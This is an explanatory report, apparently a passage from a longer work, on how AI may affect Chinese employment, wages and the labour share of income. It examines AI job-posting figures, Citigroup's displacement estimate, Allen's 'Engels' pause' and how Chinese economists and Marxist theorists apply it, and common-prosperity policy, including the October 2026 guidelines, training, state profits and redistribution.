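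Suppose people do 100 tasks, and each year machines take over five old ones while five new ones appear for people. After ten years people still have 100 tasks. But suppose machines can also do every new task two years after it appears. From the third year people lose ten tasks a year and gain five, so after ten years they have 60. How many tasks people keep depends on how long they hold their advantage in new ones, which nobody has measured well. Bai and colleagues propose shortening statutory working hours in planned steps, so that more people can share the remaining work.

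China's stable unemployment rate is not enough to show whether AI destroys more jobs than it creates. Ban Xiaohui (2026), a law professor at Wuhan University, points out in *加快构建人工智能对就业影响的应对体系* that gradual cuts through reduced hiring, expired contracts and outsourcing are slow to appear in macroeconomic figures. The available evidence is consistent with a modest effect on jobs so far, concentrated among beginners and in a few kinds of office and creative work. It is too early to tell whether it will stay modest.

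### The 789% rise in AI job postings

In October 2026 Xinhua reported that AI-related job postings had risen 789.47% in a year. The figure comes from a report on AI workers published on 16 September by Maimai, a Chinese networking and recruitment platform. It compares new postings for AI jobs in January to July 2026 with the same months of 2025. It counts only postings on Maimai, and only those in "new economy" industries, such as internet and technology companies. Xinhua mentions both limits, but people who repeat the number can easily leave them out.

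The figure counts advertisements, and a company can advertise a post several times or never fill it. The definition of an AI job is also broad. National Business Daily reports that about 61% of the postings were for developing AI applications, 25% for the underlying technology, and 14% for using AI to improve business. That last group can include sales, operations and personnel work. Maimai's founder, Lin Fan, predicts that technology companies will hire almost nobody but "AI talent" next year, and explains that they will look for AI skills in every kind of post. If an employer adds "must be able to use AI agents" to an ordinary advertisement, the count of AI jobs may rise even though the employer has not created a new job.

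Pay suggests that something like this is happening. Average monthly pay in the advertised AI jobs rose only 2.7%, to 63,160 yuan, according to Caixin's *脉脉：前7月新经济行业新发AI岗位数量增长790% 平均月薪63160元* (2026). If employers had suddenly wanted nine times as many people with the same scarce skills, they would probably have had to raise pay much more. A shift towards less specialised posts could also have held the average down.

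AI jobs made up 32.62% of new-economy postings in the first seven months of 2026, according to Guandian New Media's *脉脉人才智库发布AI人才流动报告 前7月新发AI岗位量增近8倍* (2026), which reports that new AI postings rose to nearly nine times their level a year earlier. If total postings had stayed the same, AI's share a year earlier would have been only 3.7%. Yet Maimai's separate figures for campus recruitment put AI's share at 26.41% in 2025. Companies may have looked for AI skills among graduates first, or Maimai may have defined AI jobs differently in the two reports. Either way, a ninefold increase from such a low base is weak evidence about the labour market as a whole.

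The campus figures are more useful because they include all graduate postings on the platform. The Yangtse Evening Post's *脉脉发布最新校招数据* (2026) reports that from January to May 2026 total campus postings rose 3.56%, AI postings rose 47.3%, and AI's share reached 37.56%. These figures imply that other postings fell by about 12%. For every 100 campus postings in 2025, 26 were for AI jobs and 74 for others, compared with 39 and 65 in 2026. Some of the change is probably due to existing jobs being relabelled as AI jobs, but graduates without AI skills had fewer postings to apply for than the year before.

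The pay also bears on Cai's point about who gets the new jobs. The average advertised AI job pays almost ten times as much as the 6,500-yuan call-centre job in the earlier example, and few displaced call-centre workers will qualify for one. The fastest-growing technical job, an engineer who installs AI systems at customers' workplaces, grew more than fifteenfold, while the fastest-growing non-technical job, AI product manager, grew 120%.

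### The 70 million workers at risk

The American bank Citigroup estimates that AI could eventually displace 70 million Chinese workers, but the figure is often attributed to *Workers' Daily*. The confusion goes back to coverage of the newspaper's editorial of 11 June 2026, *As the AI Wave Rolls In* (Zhang 2026), which Bloomberg reported in the same article as Citigroup's estimate. The Next Web's *China’s state-run Workers’ Daily calls for a ‘dam’ to protect labour rights* also credits the number to Citigroup, but a reader who remembers only the headline could easily attribute it to the newspaper.

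Citi's own summary, *AI Transition* (2026), estimates that AI could affect about 31% of jobs in China and that around 9.6% face a risk of displacement. 9.6% of the 725 million people in work is just under 70 million, which is almost certainly where the number comes from. The Next Web, citing a Reuters analysis, puts the share at 13.6% for workers in their twenties.

Citigroup's 70 million are people whose jobs AI might be able to take over. The bank did not predict that all of them would be unemployed, and it did not subtract new jobs from the figure. Companies may also keep workers whom AI could replace, perhaps because dismissing them is expensive or customers prefer a person. Citigroup found that little of the potential displacement had happened by April 2026, based on a survey of 1,800 people. Nearly 70% of them used AI chatbots or agents every day, but more often for themselves than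 as part of a system their employer had introduced. A consumer survey cannot measure job losses precisely, but this one helps explain how AI could be widely used and still have little effect on employment.

The estimate also has no time frame, and the number of workers displaced each year depends heavily on it. Over ten years, 70 million displaced workers would be 7 million a year, about as much as China's working-age population shrank in 2025. Over three years, it would be more than 23 million a year, nearly the total number of people now unemployed in China's towns and cities.

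## The Engels' pause: rising output with stagnant wages

Workers can lose out from AI even if most keep their jobs, because their pay may not keep up with what they produce. An Engels' pause is a period in which output per worker rises while wages barely grow. Friedrich Engels described such a period in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845, and the economic historian Robert Allen later named it after him. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese economists and Marxist theorists used the term to discuss whether AI would cause another.

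### Britain's two phases

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares the most widely used estimates of British output and wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46%, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose 90% and the real wage rose 123%.

| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
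|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Because the labour share equals the average wage divided by output per worker, these figures imply a large shift in income. If workers received 60% of national income in 1780, their share in 1840 would have been:

60% × 1.12 ÷ 1.46 = 46%

In Allen's own series, labour's share of income falls from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth. The same calculation for the second phase, starting from 50%, gives 50% × 2.23 ÷ 1.90 = 59%, and Allen finds that labour's share had returned to about its old level by 1900. During the pause, the share going to owners of capital rose from 20% to over 40%, partly at the expense of landowners.

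### Why wages stalled and then recovered

Allen's explanation depends on capital, which includes housing as well as machines and factories. The inventions of the early nineteenth century allowed each worker to produce much more, but only after somebody had paid for the equipment and for homes in the growing towns. Employers could not easily substitute capital for labour or labour for capital. Allen puts the "elasticity of substitution" between the two at about 0.2 in 1810, so if labour became 10% more expensive relative to capital, employers would raise capital per worker by only about 2%.

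Capital was therefore scarce, and the return on it rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landlords about 14% of their rents. Investment therefore grew as profits took a larger share of income, rising from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. On this account, the investment funded by high profits eventually gave Britain enough capital to match its new technology, and wages began to rise in line with output.

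Allen tested the model by fitting it to the division of income in 1770 and 1860 and using it to predict the years between. It reproduced the timing of the pause fairly well, which supports the model, though a model of one country can fit for more than one reason. Other historians attribute the pause to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846, and the later recovery to cheap American wheat.

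### The dispute over wages and prices

The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster and output grew more slowly than in Allen's figures. That would make workers the winners of the industrial revolution. Allen finds neither Clark's wage series nor his output series convincing.

Nicholas Crafts accepts that output per worker grew faster than workers' buying power, but argues that the labour share changed little. Both can be true because there are two ways to adjust a wage for prices. A worker cares about the price of food and rent, and an employer about the price of what the firm sells. Suppose a weaver's money wage rises 40% while the price of cloth stays the same and the cost of living rises 25%. The weaver can buy only 12% more, but the wage costs the employer the equivalent of 40% more cloth. If output per worker has risen 46%, the labour share falls only from 60%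 to about 57.5%, and higher living costs, such as food, would explain most of the gap between the weaver's output and buying power.

Allen partly answers this by showing that the labour share also falls when he uses the prices of the time, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, though this drop is much smaller than the simple sum suggests. Crafts also finds that technical progress was modest in this period, and concludes that it is not a precedent for rapid labour-saving technology cutting the labour share. Chinese writers mostly repeat the 46% and 12% figures without mentioning this dispute.

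### How Chinese writers took up the idea

Zhou Wen, a professor at Fudan University, warned in *Study Times* that AI's development could produce an Engels' pause. According to Zhu Yanran, Zhou listed unevenly shared gains, an unbalanced job market, rivalry over technological sovereignty and ethical risks among the signs. Zhou's remedies include laws on deepfakes, privacy and copyright, which have little to do with wages. If the term covers all of AI's problems, it loses the precise meaning Allen gave it.

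On 22 October, the day before the State Council published its guidelines, a studio of the state-run China News Service held a seminar on the subject, which it reported in *AI时代别让“恩格斯停顿”重演* (2026). Wei Qijia justified regulating "non-essential" replacement of workers by arguing that technology is neutral and what matters is how it is used. Su Jian, an economist at Peking University, was less worried and pointed out that sewing machines and computers lowered costs and so created new demand. Zhao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also expects a good long-run outcome, but wants a slower transition.

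Wang Song, who teaches economics at the Central Party School, gives the most historical account, treating the pause as a temporary phase of each industrial revolution. Wang argues that rich countries got out of it because workers won collective wage bargaining, a wider division of labour created more jobs, and rich countries extracted value from poorer ones through unequal trade. Wang thinks digital technology is now changing all three conditions.

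Zhang Yi (2026), chief economist at a securities firm, argues in *人工智能浪潮下，如何避免“恩格斯停顿”？* that the pause is a delay and "not fate", and that China can avoid it. (Zhang says Engels recorded the 46% and 12% figures in 1845, but Allen calculated them from modern estimates.) Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua, who wants a stronger safety net, also treats the danger as manageable through policy.

Li Jia, an economist at Singapore Management University, and Zhang Dandan are less confident that a pause would end by itself. They engage most closely with Allen's model, in a four-part series for Caixin. In the third part, they point out that Allen's recovery depended on machines needing workers to run them. But more AI computing power can directly widen the range of tasks that machines do alone. If so, investment could continue for decades without making labour scarce.

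Li and Zhang Dandan see one reason for hope in modern capital markets, which can raise money for computing and electricity much faster than British factory owners could from their own profits. But AI equipment loses its value quickly, and a few people may own most of it. They conclude that the outcome depends largely on whether companies use AI to do existing work more cheaply or to help people make new things. This is close to Cai Fang's position.

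### The Marxist argument, premise by premise

Marx distinguished the machine from the capitalist use of it, as The Paper recalls in *破解人工智能时代的“恩格斯停顿”* (2026). From this distinction several Chinese theorists derive an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI greatly raises what workers can produce.
2. Who gains from this depends on the relations of production, meaning who owns the machines and data and how owners and workers divide the income.
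3. Where private capital is in charge, owners use AI to increase profits, so wages fall behind.
4. A society can change these relations, so it can prevent a pause.

The first premise needs a time scale. *人工智能技术潜力不会自动转化为生产率增长* (2026), on the website of the Central Committee's journal *Qiushi*, explains that companies buy the hardware and models first and often see higher productivity only after they have reorganised their work. So the premise may well be true of the 2030s and still explain little of what happened to wages in 2025.

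Allen's evidence partly supports the second argument. Ownership determines who receives the profits, but in Allen's model the size of the profit share depends on technology, particularly on how easily machines and workers can replace each other. If the British public had owned every factory in 1820, it would have received the profits, but capital would still have been scarce and wages might still have stagnated. Public ownership can therefore make a falling labour share less harmful without preventing it.

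In *人工智能时代“恩格斯停顿”的形成机制* (2026), Qi Hao, an economist at Renmin University, defends the third premise in its strong form, arguing that the pause is a necessary and recurring result of capitalist accumulation. In Qi's account, companies train models on books and websites that contain common knowledge, often without paying for it, then use the models to simplify jobs and weaken workers' bargaining position. Qi expects Western countries to suffer more because they have moved so much of their workforce from factories into office jobs that AI can do.

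British history is hard to reconcile with the strong form of this argument. Private capital owned the factories in both 1820 and 1880, yet by 1880 wages were growing faster than output per worker. Qi can reply that the pause returns with each new technology, but something other than a change of ownership must still have ended the first one. Wang's three conditions explain what did. They also weaken the case against capitalism itself, since British workers won collective bargaining under it.

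The fourth premise follows easily from Wang's version, in which particular institutions matter. It is much more demanding in Liu Haijun's version. Liu, a professor of Marxism at Tianjin Normal University, argues in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* (2021) that only replacing private ownership with public ownership can end the harm.

### Does the argument exempt China?

Miao Yijing (2026) of South China Agricultural University argues that China's system protects the country from an Engels' pause. In *跨越“恩格斯停顿”的历史唯物主义解答*, Miao writes that public ownership remains the mainstay of the economy and that state firms dominate its key sectors, which helps ensure that technology serves everyone. Miao does not think this is enough, and also wants labour to receive a larger share of income.

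However, state firms do not dominate AI itself. Zhou Li (2026), in a survey of world AI, names Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu as China's leading model developers. None is state-owned, although local government funds have invested in Zhipu. Most of the firms that will use AI to reorganise office work are also private. If private ownership causes the pause, as Qi and Liu Haijun argue, it could occur in much of China's AI economy.

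*Qiushi*'s website describes much the same behaviour in China that Qi describes in the West. *我国人工智能驱动生产率增长面临哪些挑战* (2026) reports that the gains from AI go mostly to leading firms, platforms and some highly skilled workers, and that many companies use AI mainly to cut staff and replace repetitive work. In a survey of nearly 130 Chinese entrepreneurs, almost 70% said AI's greatest value was in lowering costs and raising efficiency. At the seminar, Zhao Wen said that AI companies were making excess profits from public data and infrastructure, and did not limit the point to foreign companies.

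A defender of the exemption can argue that the Chinese state controls private capital more firmly than Western governments do. It owns the big banks and can force technology companies to change their business, as it did with the delivery platforms in 2021. This is a serious argument, but the government can use that power to speed up AI adoption as well as to protect wages. Even a state-owned bank lowers the labour share when it replaces its call-centre staff, and households benefit only if the state spends the extra profit on them.

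China meets Wang's first condition less well than many capitalist countries do. Its only legal trade union federation is under Party leadership, and workers cannot form an independent union to bargain over pay. Wang credits collective bargaining with raising wages abroad, but the reported recommendations for today are "harmonious labour relations", support for innovation in smaller firms and global cooperation.

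Zhang Yi is optimistic for a different reason. Chinese developers tend to publish their models for anyone to use, which Zhang calls a form of "predistribution" because it spreads the gains before any tax or benefit does. Zhou Li notes that companies can download the three developers' latest models without paying a licence fee. Free access should stop a few developers from collecting most of the profit. But the direct benefit goes to the company that downloads the model, which can then replace a bookkeeper even more cheaply. Workers gain if competition forces companies to pass the savings on in lower prices, or if they can use the model to earn more themselves.

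So the Marxist argument does not give China a general exemption. On the strong version, China's private AI sector is part of the problem. On Wang's version, the outcome depends on whether workers have institutions that raise their pay as output grows, and China has to show that it has them.

### Is a pause happening, or only possible?

Chinese writers use the term "Engels' pause" for claims of very different strength. Dong Jianming (2026), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes in *停顿、加速与数字时代的资本逻辑* that the digital pause is already here, with wealth soaring for the few who control platforms and key technology while many others' incomes stagnate. Zhou Wen says only that such a pause could form. *Qiushi*'s website warns of possible "jobless growth" if policymakers handle the transition badly.

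The claim that a pause is under way requires that output per worker has outgrown pay for several years, that the labour share has fallen, and that AI is a main cause. Qi's figures meet the second condition for the United States, where the labour share was 51.6% in 2025, five percentage points lower than in 2000, so pay fell about 9% behind output per worker. Britain's gap between 1780 and 1840 was 23%. But ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so generative AI cannot have caused most of a decline that began in 2000. Qi is more cautious than Dong and calls the decline a sign of risk.

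There is less evidence for China. Neither Zhang Yi nor the speakers quoted from the October seminar gave a figure for the labour share, so the closest substitute is the gap in 2025 between growth in output per worker (6.1%) and growth in migrant workers' pay (2.3%). If all wages had grown as slowly as migrants' wages, a labour share of 50% would have fallen to 48.2% in one year. At that rate, the gap between output per worker and wages would take a little over seven years to grow as large as the one that opened in Britain over 60 years.

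That is a reason to watch the figures closely, but it does not establish a pause, because migrants are a minority of workers and one year is too short to show a trend. Crafts's point about prices also applies. If the prices of what Chinese companies sell fell while consumer prices stayed flat, labour cost those companies more than the 2.3% suggests, and the labour share fell less. Many migrants also work in construction, where the property slump is a likelier cause of slow pay growth than AI.

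The claim that China *could* have a pause is much easier to support. The five-year plan promises that household incomes will grow in step with the economy and that pay will grow in step with output per worker. These promises differ when the workforce is shrinking, because output per worker then grows faster than GDP. At 2025's rates, pay that grew 5% a year would keep up with GDP but not with output per worker. A labour share of 50% would fall to about 47.5% in five years, while officials could still report that pay was keeping pace with the economy.

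Zhang Yi wants the government to regularly publish output per worker and real wages for each industry. If pay fell behind output mainly in software, finance and customer service, where companies are adopting AI agents, that would be much stronger evidence that AI was responsible than national averages can provide.

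## Common prosperity: the official doctrine on dividing the gains

If pay falls behind output, a government can accept the gap, help workers win higher pay, or tax the owners and spend the money on everyone. The Communist Party's doctrine on this choice is called common prosperity, and its stated aim is to narrow gaps in income and wealth as the country grows richer. The phrase dates from the 1950s. Deng Xiaoping later let some people and regions get rich first, on the understanding that the others would catch up, and Xi Jinping has made helping them catch up an official priority.

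Officials distinguish three channels of distribution. Primary distribution is income from the market, such as wages, profits, interest and rent. Secondary distribution is redistribution through taxes, social insurance and public spending. Tertiary distribution is voluntary giving, which the Peking University economist Li Yining added to the list in the 1990s. For example, an AI company's salaries and dividends are primary distribution, a rural pension that the state funds from the company's taxes is secondary, and a school that the company's founder endows is tertiary.

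Charitable giving is the smallest channel, and in China it is not always fully voluntary. In August 2021, the day after a Party meeting on common prosperity, Tencent promised 50 billion yuan to support the goal. Two weeks later Alibaba, which regulators had fined 18 billion yuan that April, promised 100 billion. Together the two promises equaled a one-time payment of about 107 yuan for each person in China.

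### Xi's 2021 speech and the warning against "welfarism"

*Qiushi* published Xi's speech at that meeting in October 2021 under the title *扎实推动共同富裕*. Xi wanted clear progress by 2035, and he wanted gaps in income and consumption to be within a "reasonable range", which he did not define, by the middle of the century. He called for greater use of taxes, social insurance and transfers. More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he also said that the new technological revolution was affecting jobs and incomes, in some ways for the worse.

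Xi set out most of the doctrine's limits in the same speech. He rejected equal incomes for all and said that prosperity had to come from hard work and ingenuity. The best-known limit is his warning against "welfarism". He said that the government cannot take care of everything and that, even when China is richer, it must not promise too much and fall into the trap of feeding idlers. That December he told the Party's annual economic conference that the country must first make the cake bigger and then divide it well.

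Two arguments support this warning. The first is that governments find it hard to withdraw a benefit, so a promise they make in good years can outlast the revenue that paid for it. China has good reason to worry about this, with 323 million people aged 60 or over. The second is that generous benefits make people stop working. Li Wenlong (2026), who heads a digital-economy institute in Zhejiang, applies this second argument to AI in *AI加速发展期需构建社会新平衡体系*. Li wants a tax on some uses of AI that replace workers to fund retraining and a safety net, but fears that overly universal support would encourage idleness.

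The evidence for the argument about idleness is weaker. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient*, re-examined seven randomised trials of cash transfers in six developing countries and found no systematic fall in work. The payments were small, so the trials don't show whether generous ones would reduce work. How officials withdraw a benefit as earnings rise also affects the incentive to work. China's minimum living allowance, in its simplest form, tops income up to a fixed line. If the line is 800 yuan a month, someone who earns 500 receives 300, and someone who earns 700 receives 100. Earning the extra 200 yuan leaves total income at 800, which discourages work even though the allowance is very low.

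With the words "even when", Xi's speech ruled out excessive guarantees at any level of wealth. Under the doctrine as he stated it, the higher output that AI might bring would not by itself remove that limit, despite the common hope that AI will make a country rich enough to be generous.

### What the texts of 2025 and 2026 kept and changed

The official doctrine still emphasizes effort. In August 2026, People's Daily quoted Xi's sentence about hard work near the start of an article called *在鼓励勤劳致富中促进共同富裕* (roughly, "promoting common prosperity by encouraging people to get rich through hard work").

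Pressure on the rich has faded somewhat. Xi called in his speech for progress on a property tax, and the legislature authorised trials that October. In March 2022 the finance ministry said conditions were not right for extending them that year.

Officials now talk more about "investing in people", which means shifting public money towards education, health, skills and social security. The phrase appears in the Central Committee's proposals of October 2025 and the five-year plan of March 2026. In the employment plan of June 2026 and the October guidelines, the State Council says this should be closely combined with "investing in things", such as infrastructure and factories, but does not say which should take priority when money is short.

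Weak consumer demand has also created an economic reason to share the gains. Wang Yan and Wu Yijun (2026) of Boston University report in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* that output in high-technology manufacturing grew 16.7% in the year to August 2026, while retail sales grew 0.4%. They argue that weak consumption will eventually hold back growth if households cannot buy what the new machines produce. On this view, dividing the cake helps to make it bigger, which is hard to reconcile with Xi's sequence of making it bigger first and then dividing it.

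The Central Committee's proposals also called for labour to receive a larger share of primary distribution. Guo Kaiming and Wang Yubing (2026) of Sun Yat-sen University report in *保障劳动者充分共享人工智能技术红利* that labour's share rose from 48.0% in 2010 to 53.2% in 2023, while it was falling in the United States and Britain. This is a success for the doctrine and is evidence against the idea that an Engels' pause had begun before 2023. But the data end before companies began using AI agents on any scale, and Guo and Wang expect automation to lower the share unless enough new tasks for people appear.

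Chinese GDP was about 140 trillion yuan in 2025, so one percentage point of labour share is worth roughly 1.4 trillion yuan a year, or 21 times the central government's employment subsidies for 2026. A modest change in what companies pay workers can matter more than almost any scheme to compensate them afterwards, which is a sensible reason for the Party to concentrate on primary distribution. Compensating workers for a modest fall in the share would also be very expensive.

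### The distribution clause of the October 2026 guidelines

Clause 15 of the October 2026 guidelines covers "improving the income-distribution mechanism" as AI develops. The table breaks the clause's two sentences into phrases.

| What the State Council General Office asks for | Who would gain directly |
|---|---|
| "Guide" companies to set up pay systems suited to people who work in AI | AI staff |
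| Improve pay incentives for high-level talent that reward the value of knowledge | Leading researchers and engineers |
| Carry out the reference guidance on minimum pay for different categories of skilled workers | Skilled workers, if employers follow it |
| Develop innovative forms of work such as "intelligent agency" | People who can work with AI agents |
| "Encourage" companies to invest more in public-interest AI and open-source communities | Anyone able to use the tools |
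| Help workers extend their abilities and raise the value of their labour | Workers who learn to use AI |
| Get more workers to take an active part in technical progress and benefit from it | Workers who take part |

News reports tend to quote only the second sentence, which starts with the new forms of work. Zhu Yanran's article on the guidelines does this under a heading about improving distribution. The extract mentions public-interest technology and workers' participation but leaves out the opening sentence on pay, two-thirds of which concerns people already among the best paid in the country. Higher rewards for leading engineers may speed up innovation, but they would widen income gaps in the short run.

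The guidelines do not define "intelligent agency" (*zhineng daili*). It most likely means that one person sells a service that AI agents mostly carry out, such as a former bookkeeper who runs the accounts of 30 small shops. That person would receive the income from the higher productivity, which is an attractive way to share AI's gains. But it only works while customers still need an intermediary, and the bookkeeper's new business may well replace several other bookkeepers.

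The last phrase puts taking part in technical progress before benefiting from it, which fits the rest of the doctrine, in which people benefit as participants. A 58-year-old cashier who loses a job and never learns to use AI gets nothing from clause 15.

The rest of the guidelines contain no new tax on AI, no new cash transfer and no public claim on AI income. The General Office comes closest in the last sentence of clause 14, where it asks officials to make good use of the "dividends" of AI development to protect jobs and improve people's lives. This could become the basis for a fund or a levy, but the clause doesn't specify a source of money, an amount or a ministry to collect it. In clause 3, the General Office tells government investment funds to support AI companies "in a market-based way". The state will therefore own parts of some AI companies, but the clause contains no instruction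 on sharing the returns.

Some research does support Clause 15. *人工智能、技能剥离与企业收入差距* (Liu Dongsheng and Yuan Yuan, 2026) combines job advertisements with the annual reports of listed Chinese companies. It finds that greater use of AI raised ordinary employees' average pay markedly and managers' only slightly, which narrowed the pay gap inside companies. The paper attributes this to ordinary staff needing more valuable skills, such as solving complex problems.

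An average can also rise because the lowest-paid people leave. Suppose a company pays 50 people 5,000 yuan a month and another 50 people 10,000. If it dismisses half of the lower-paid group, average pay rises 11% although nobody has had a raise. Pay gaps inside a company are also only part of inequality. Lu Yan and Gui Lincui (2025) look across industries and occupations in *人工智能技术对我国就业及收入的影响分析* and conclude that AI will very probably widen income gaps.

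### Insurance, training, cheap AI and data

The state already has several ways to spread the gains without a new tax. In clause 14, the General Office encourages flexible workers to join the employees' pension scheme, which pays far more than the basic scheme for residents. But a self-employed courier who joins must make the whole contribution, so the scheme transfers very little of the platform's profit to the courier. An employee on 6,000 yuan a month normally contributes 8%, or 480 yuan, and the employer adds 16%, or 960 yuan. The courier contributes 20% of a chosen base, which usually cannot be lower than 60% of the local average wage. Where that average is 7,000 yuan, the minimum contribution is 840 yuan a month, or 14% of the income of a courier who earns 6,000 yuan.

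Training is the part of "investing in people" with the clearest numbers. The five-year plan provides for 50 million subsidised training places, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *为劳动者铺就技能成才之路* (2026). Li Runzhao reports in *从普惠到精准，筑牢职工的数字成长底座* (2026) that the city of Fuzhou spent 16.36 million yuan on 8,545 places in digital occupations in 2025. That is about 1,900 yuan a place. At that price the national programme would cost some 96 billion yuan over five years, or 19 billion a year, which is less than 0.02% of GDP. A short course at 1,900 yuan can teach a machine operator to use a new control panel, but is unlikely to turn a call-centre worker into an engineer.

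Officials also count cheap access to AI as a way of sharing its gains. *Economic Daily* reports in *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026) that people around the world have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, and that the national open-source community has over 11 million users. The download count can exceed the number of people using the models, since a single developer's servers may download the same model thousands of times. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, says that open source lowers research costs for small companies.

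Jiang Yuhao (2026) makes a stronger case for openness in *从巨头主导到“创新民主化”*. Jiang thinks AI benefits few people because a handful of large companies decide what it is for, and they favour automation. Open models and shared platforms would let smaller firms, researchers and shop-floor workers develop their own uses. For example, a nurse might want software that shortens paperwork, while a hospital-software company would rather sell a system that needs fewer nurses. In Jiang's account, sharing means having a say in the technology as well as a share of the income. Workers would still need time, money and their employer's consent to develop such uses.

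Data offers a more direct claim to a share of the gains. Since 2019 the Party has listed data, alongside labour, land and capital, as a factor of production that should earn a return according to its contribution. In clause 2 of the guidelines, the General Office promises small firms and the self-employed lawful and equal use of data and algorithms, but does not mention paying the people whose writing, driving or shopping produced the data. The central data policy of December 2022 tends to reward whoever invests in collecting and processing the data, usually a company. A research group at the Pangoal Institution, a Beijing think tank, argues in *分配成为决定AI社会走向的关键* (2026) that ordinary users are the real producers and should share the income. The principle of paying each factor for its contribution could support either side, because it does not settle whether the data is the company's contribution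 or the users'.

### State profits and state shares

A government that owns companies can share their profits without taxing anyone. China's non-financial state-owned companies made about 4.35 trillion yuan in profit in 2024, according to the finance ministry. The separate budget that collects the state's income from its companies received about 680 billion yuan, equal to roughly 16% of those profits. Much of that money goes back into state companies. In 2013 the Party promised to raise the share of this income going to the public budget to 30% by 2020 and to spend more of it on people's welfare.

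Under a 2017 plan, central and local governments also transfer 10% of their shares in state firms to social security funds. By the end of 2020, 93 central companies and financial institutions had handed over state capital worth 1.68 trillion yuan, or about 1,200 yuan for each person in China. Most of it went to the National Social Security Fund, a reserve for the pension costs of an ageing population. If the shares paid dividends of 3% a year, they would bring in about 50 billion yuan annually. Sharing this among the roughly 180 million people who draw the residents' pension would add 23 yuan a month to a payment that averages a little over 200 yuan.

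The bank from the earlier example shows how slowly money moves through this channel. Suppose the state owns the whole bank, the software costs nothing, and replacing 650 call-centre workers saves 51 million yuan a year in wages. Corporate income tax at 25% takes 12.75 million. If the bank pays out 30% of the remaining profit, its owners receive about 11.5 million, of which the social security fund, with 10% of the shares, gets 1.15 million. The bank keeps nearly 27 million. For every 100 yuan that workers no longer earn, the fund receives about 2 yuan, and the treasury and other state owners receive about 45. Whether any of that reaches the 650 workers depends on the budget.

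State ownership is also concentrated in banks, energy and telecoms, while the leading AI developers are mostly private. The Pangoal group therefore proposes a sovereign wealth fund that would buy strategic stakes in AI companies, computing centres, chipmakers and energy suppliers, and use the returns to support everyone. China's national AI industry fund, which began in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, is a possible starting point. But even a very good return of 10% would yield 6 billion yuan a year, or just over 4 yuan per person. To replace a meaningful part of people's wages, the fund would need to be hundreds of times bigger, and the state would have to buy its stakes before AI companies became expensive.

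### How far taxes and transfers reduce inequality now

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. Economists measure how much a state redistributes by comparing the coefficient for market income with the one for income after taxes and transfers. Causa and Hermansen (2017) found in *Income Redistribution through Taxes and Transfers across OECD Countries* that taxes and transfers reduced inequality among working-age people by slightly more than a quarter across the rich countries of the OECD.

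China's statistics bureau publishes a Gini coefficient only for income after taxes and transfers. It was 0.467 in 2022. If China redistributed as much as the average OECD country, its coefficient for market income would be about 0.62, which is extremely unequal even by world standards. If the market coefficient were 0.50, taxes and transfers would reduce it by only 7%, and if it were 0.55, by 15%. Estimates from household surveys depend heavily on whether researchers count pensions as state transfers or as pay earned earlier. The true reduction is very likely well below the OECD average, though the official data are not enough to calculate it exactly.

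The weak effect is unsurprising given the system's design. Personal income tax, the main tax that takes a larger share from higher incomes, raised only about 1% of GDP in 2024, compared with around 8% in the average OECD country. China relies more on value-added tax, which takes a larger share of income from poorer households because they spend most of what they earn. Pensions are the largest transfer, and their size depends on the work people did before they retired. A retired urban employee typically receives more than 3,000 yuan a month, about 15 times as much as a retired farmer in the residents' scheme.

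AI could weaken redistribution further even without a change in the rules. Wang and Wu point out that pension contributions come from wages, so the scheme runs short if profits grow faster than payrolls. A drop of one percentage point in the labour share would cut total pay by up to 1.4 trillion yuan. If all of that pay were subject to the usual 24% contribution, the pension funds would lose about 340 billion yuan a year. The real loss would be smaller because many workers contribute less or nothing, but it would come just as more people needed help.

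### Large-scale sharing or work first?

Cai Fang makes the best case for reading common prosperity as preparation for large-scale sharing. In *人工智能时代的社会保障* (2025), Cai wants China to move from "residual" welfare, which helps people only after the market and their families have failed them, to "institutional" welfare, which covers everyone by default. Government social spending would rise as a share of GDP. Cai's slogan is "distribute first, to help growth". The state would spend now and balance its budget over generations, because AI should make later generations more productive. This nearly reverses Xi's sequence. It is also risky, because if the productivity gains are late or small, later generations will have to pay for the spending without the expected income.

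Cai also answers the fear of idleness. Zhu Yanran reports Cai's view that AI makes it harder to tell whether someone is out of work for personal reasons or because of a change in the whole economy. An official who cannot tell will either refuse help to people who need it or pay some who do not. Cai prefers the second mistake, and so wants coverage to become more universal.

The official documents fit the other reading better. Under the guidelines, almost every benefit comes through a job, a skill or an insurance contribution. The numerical targets for sharing cover training places and insured workers, and none specifies how much income should move from the owners of AI to everyone else. In AI Plus, the State Council promised that all the people would share in AI's benefits, but its percentage targets are for adoption. Even Liu Enzhi, who wants a stable income for displaced workers, proposes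 it only for a transition.

That preference is reasonable as long as other work exists. A job gives people experience and standing that a payment does not, and higher pay is worth far more than any current transfer. But the warning about idlers applies only to people who could work and choose not to. If Cai is right that AI will destroy jobs faster than it creates them, a growing number of people will be unable to find work, and the warning will not apply to them. The doctrine would then allow much larger support without openly contradicting Xi.

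Free or cheap public services would be the easiest to reconcile with Xi's speech, which endorsed basic guarantees that reach everyone. Officials can also present better schools, health care and rural pensions as investing in people. Regular cash payments to healthy working-age adults would be much harder to reconcile with the speech. The Pangoal group was able to publish a plan for such payments in a Shanghai business newspaper, so the idea is not taboo, but no State Council document up to October 2026 had adopted it.

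## Who would pay displaced workers: insurance, levies and basic income

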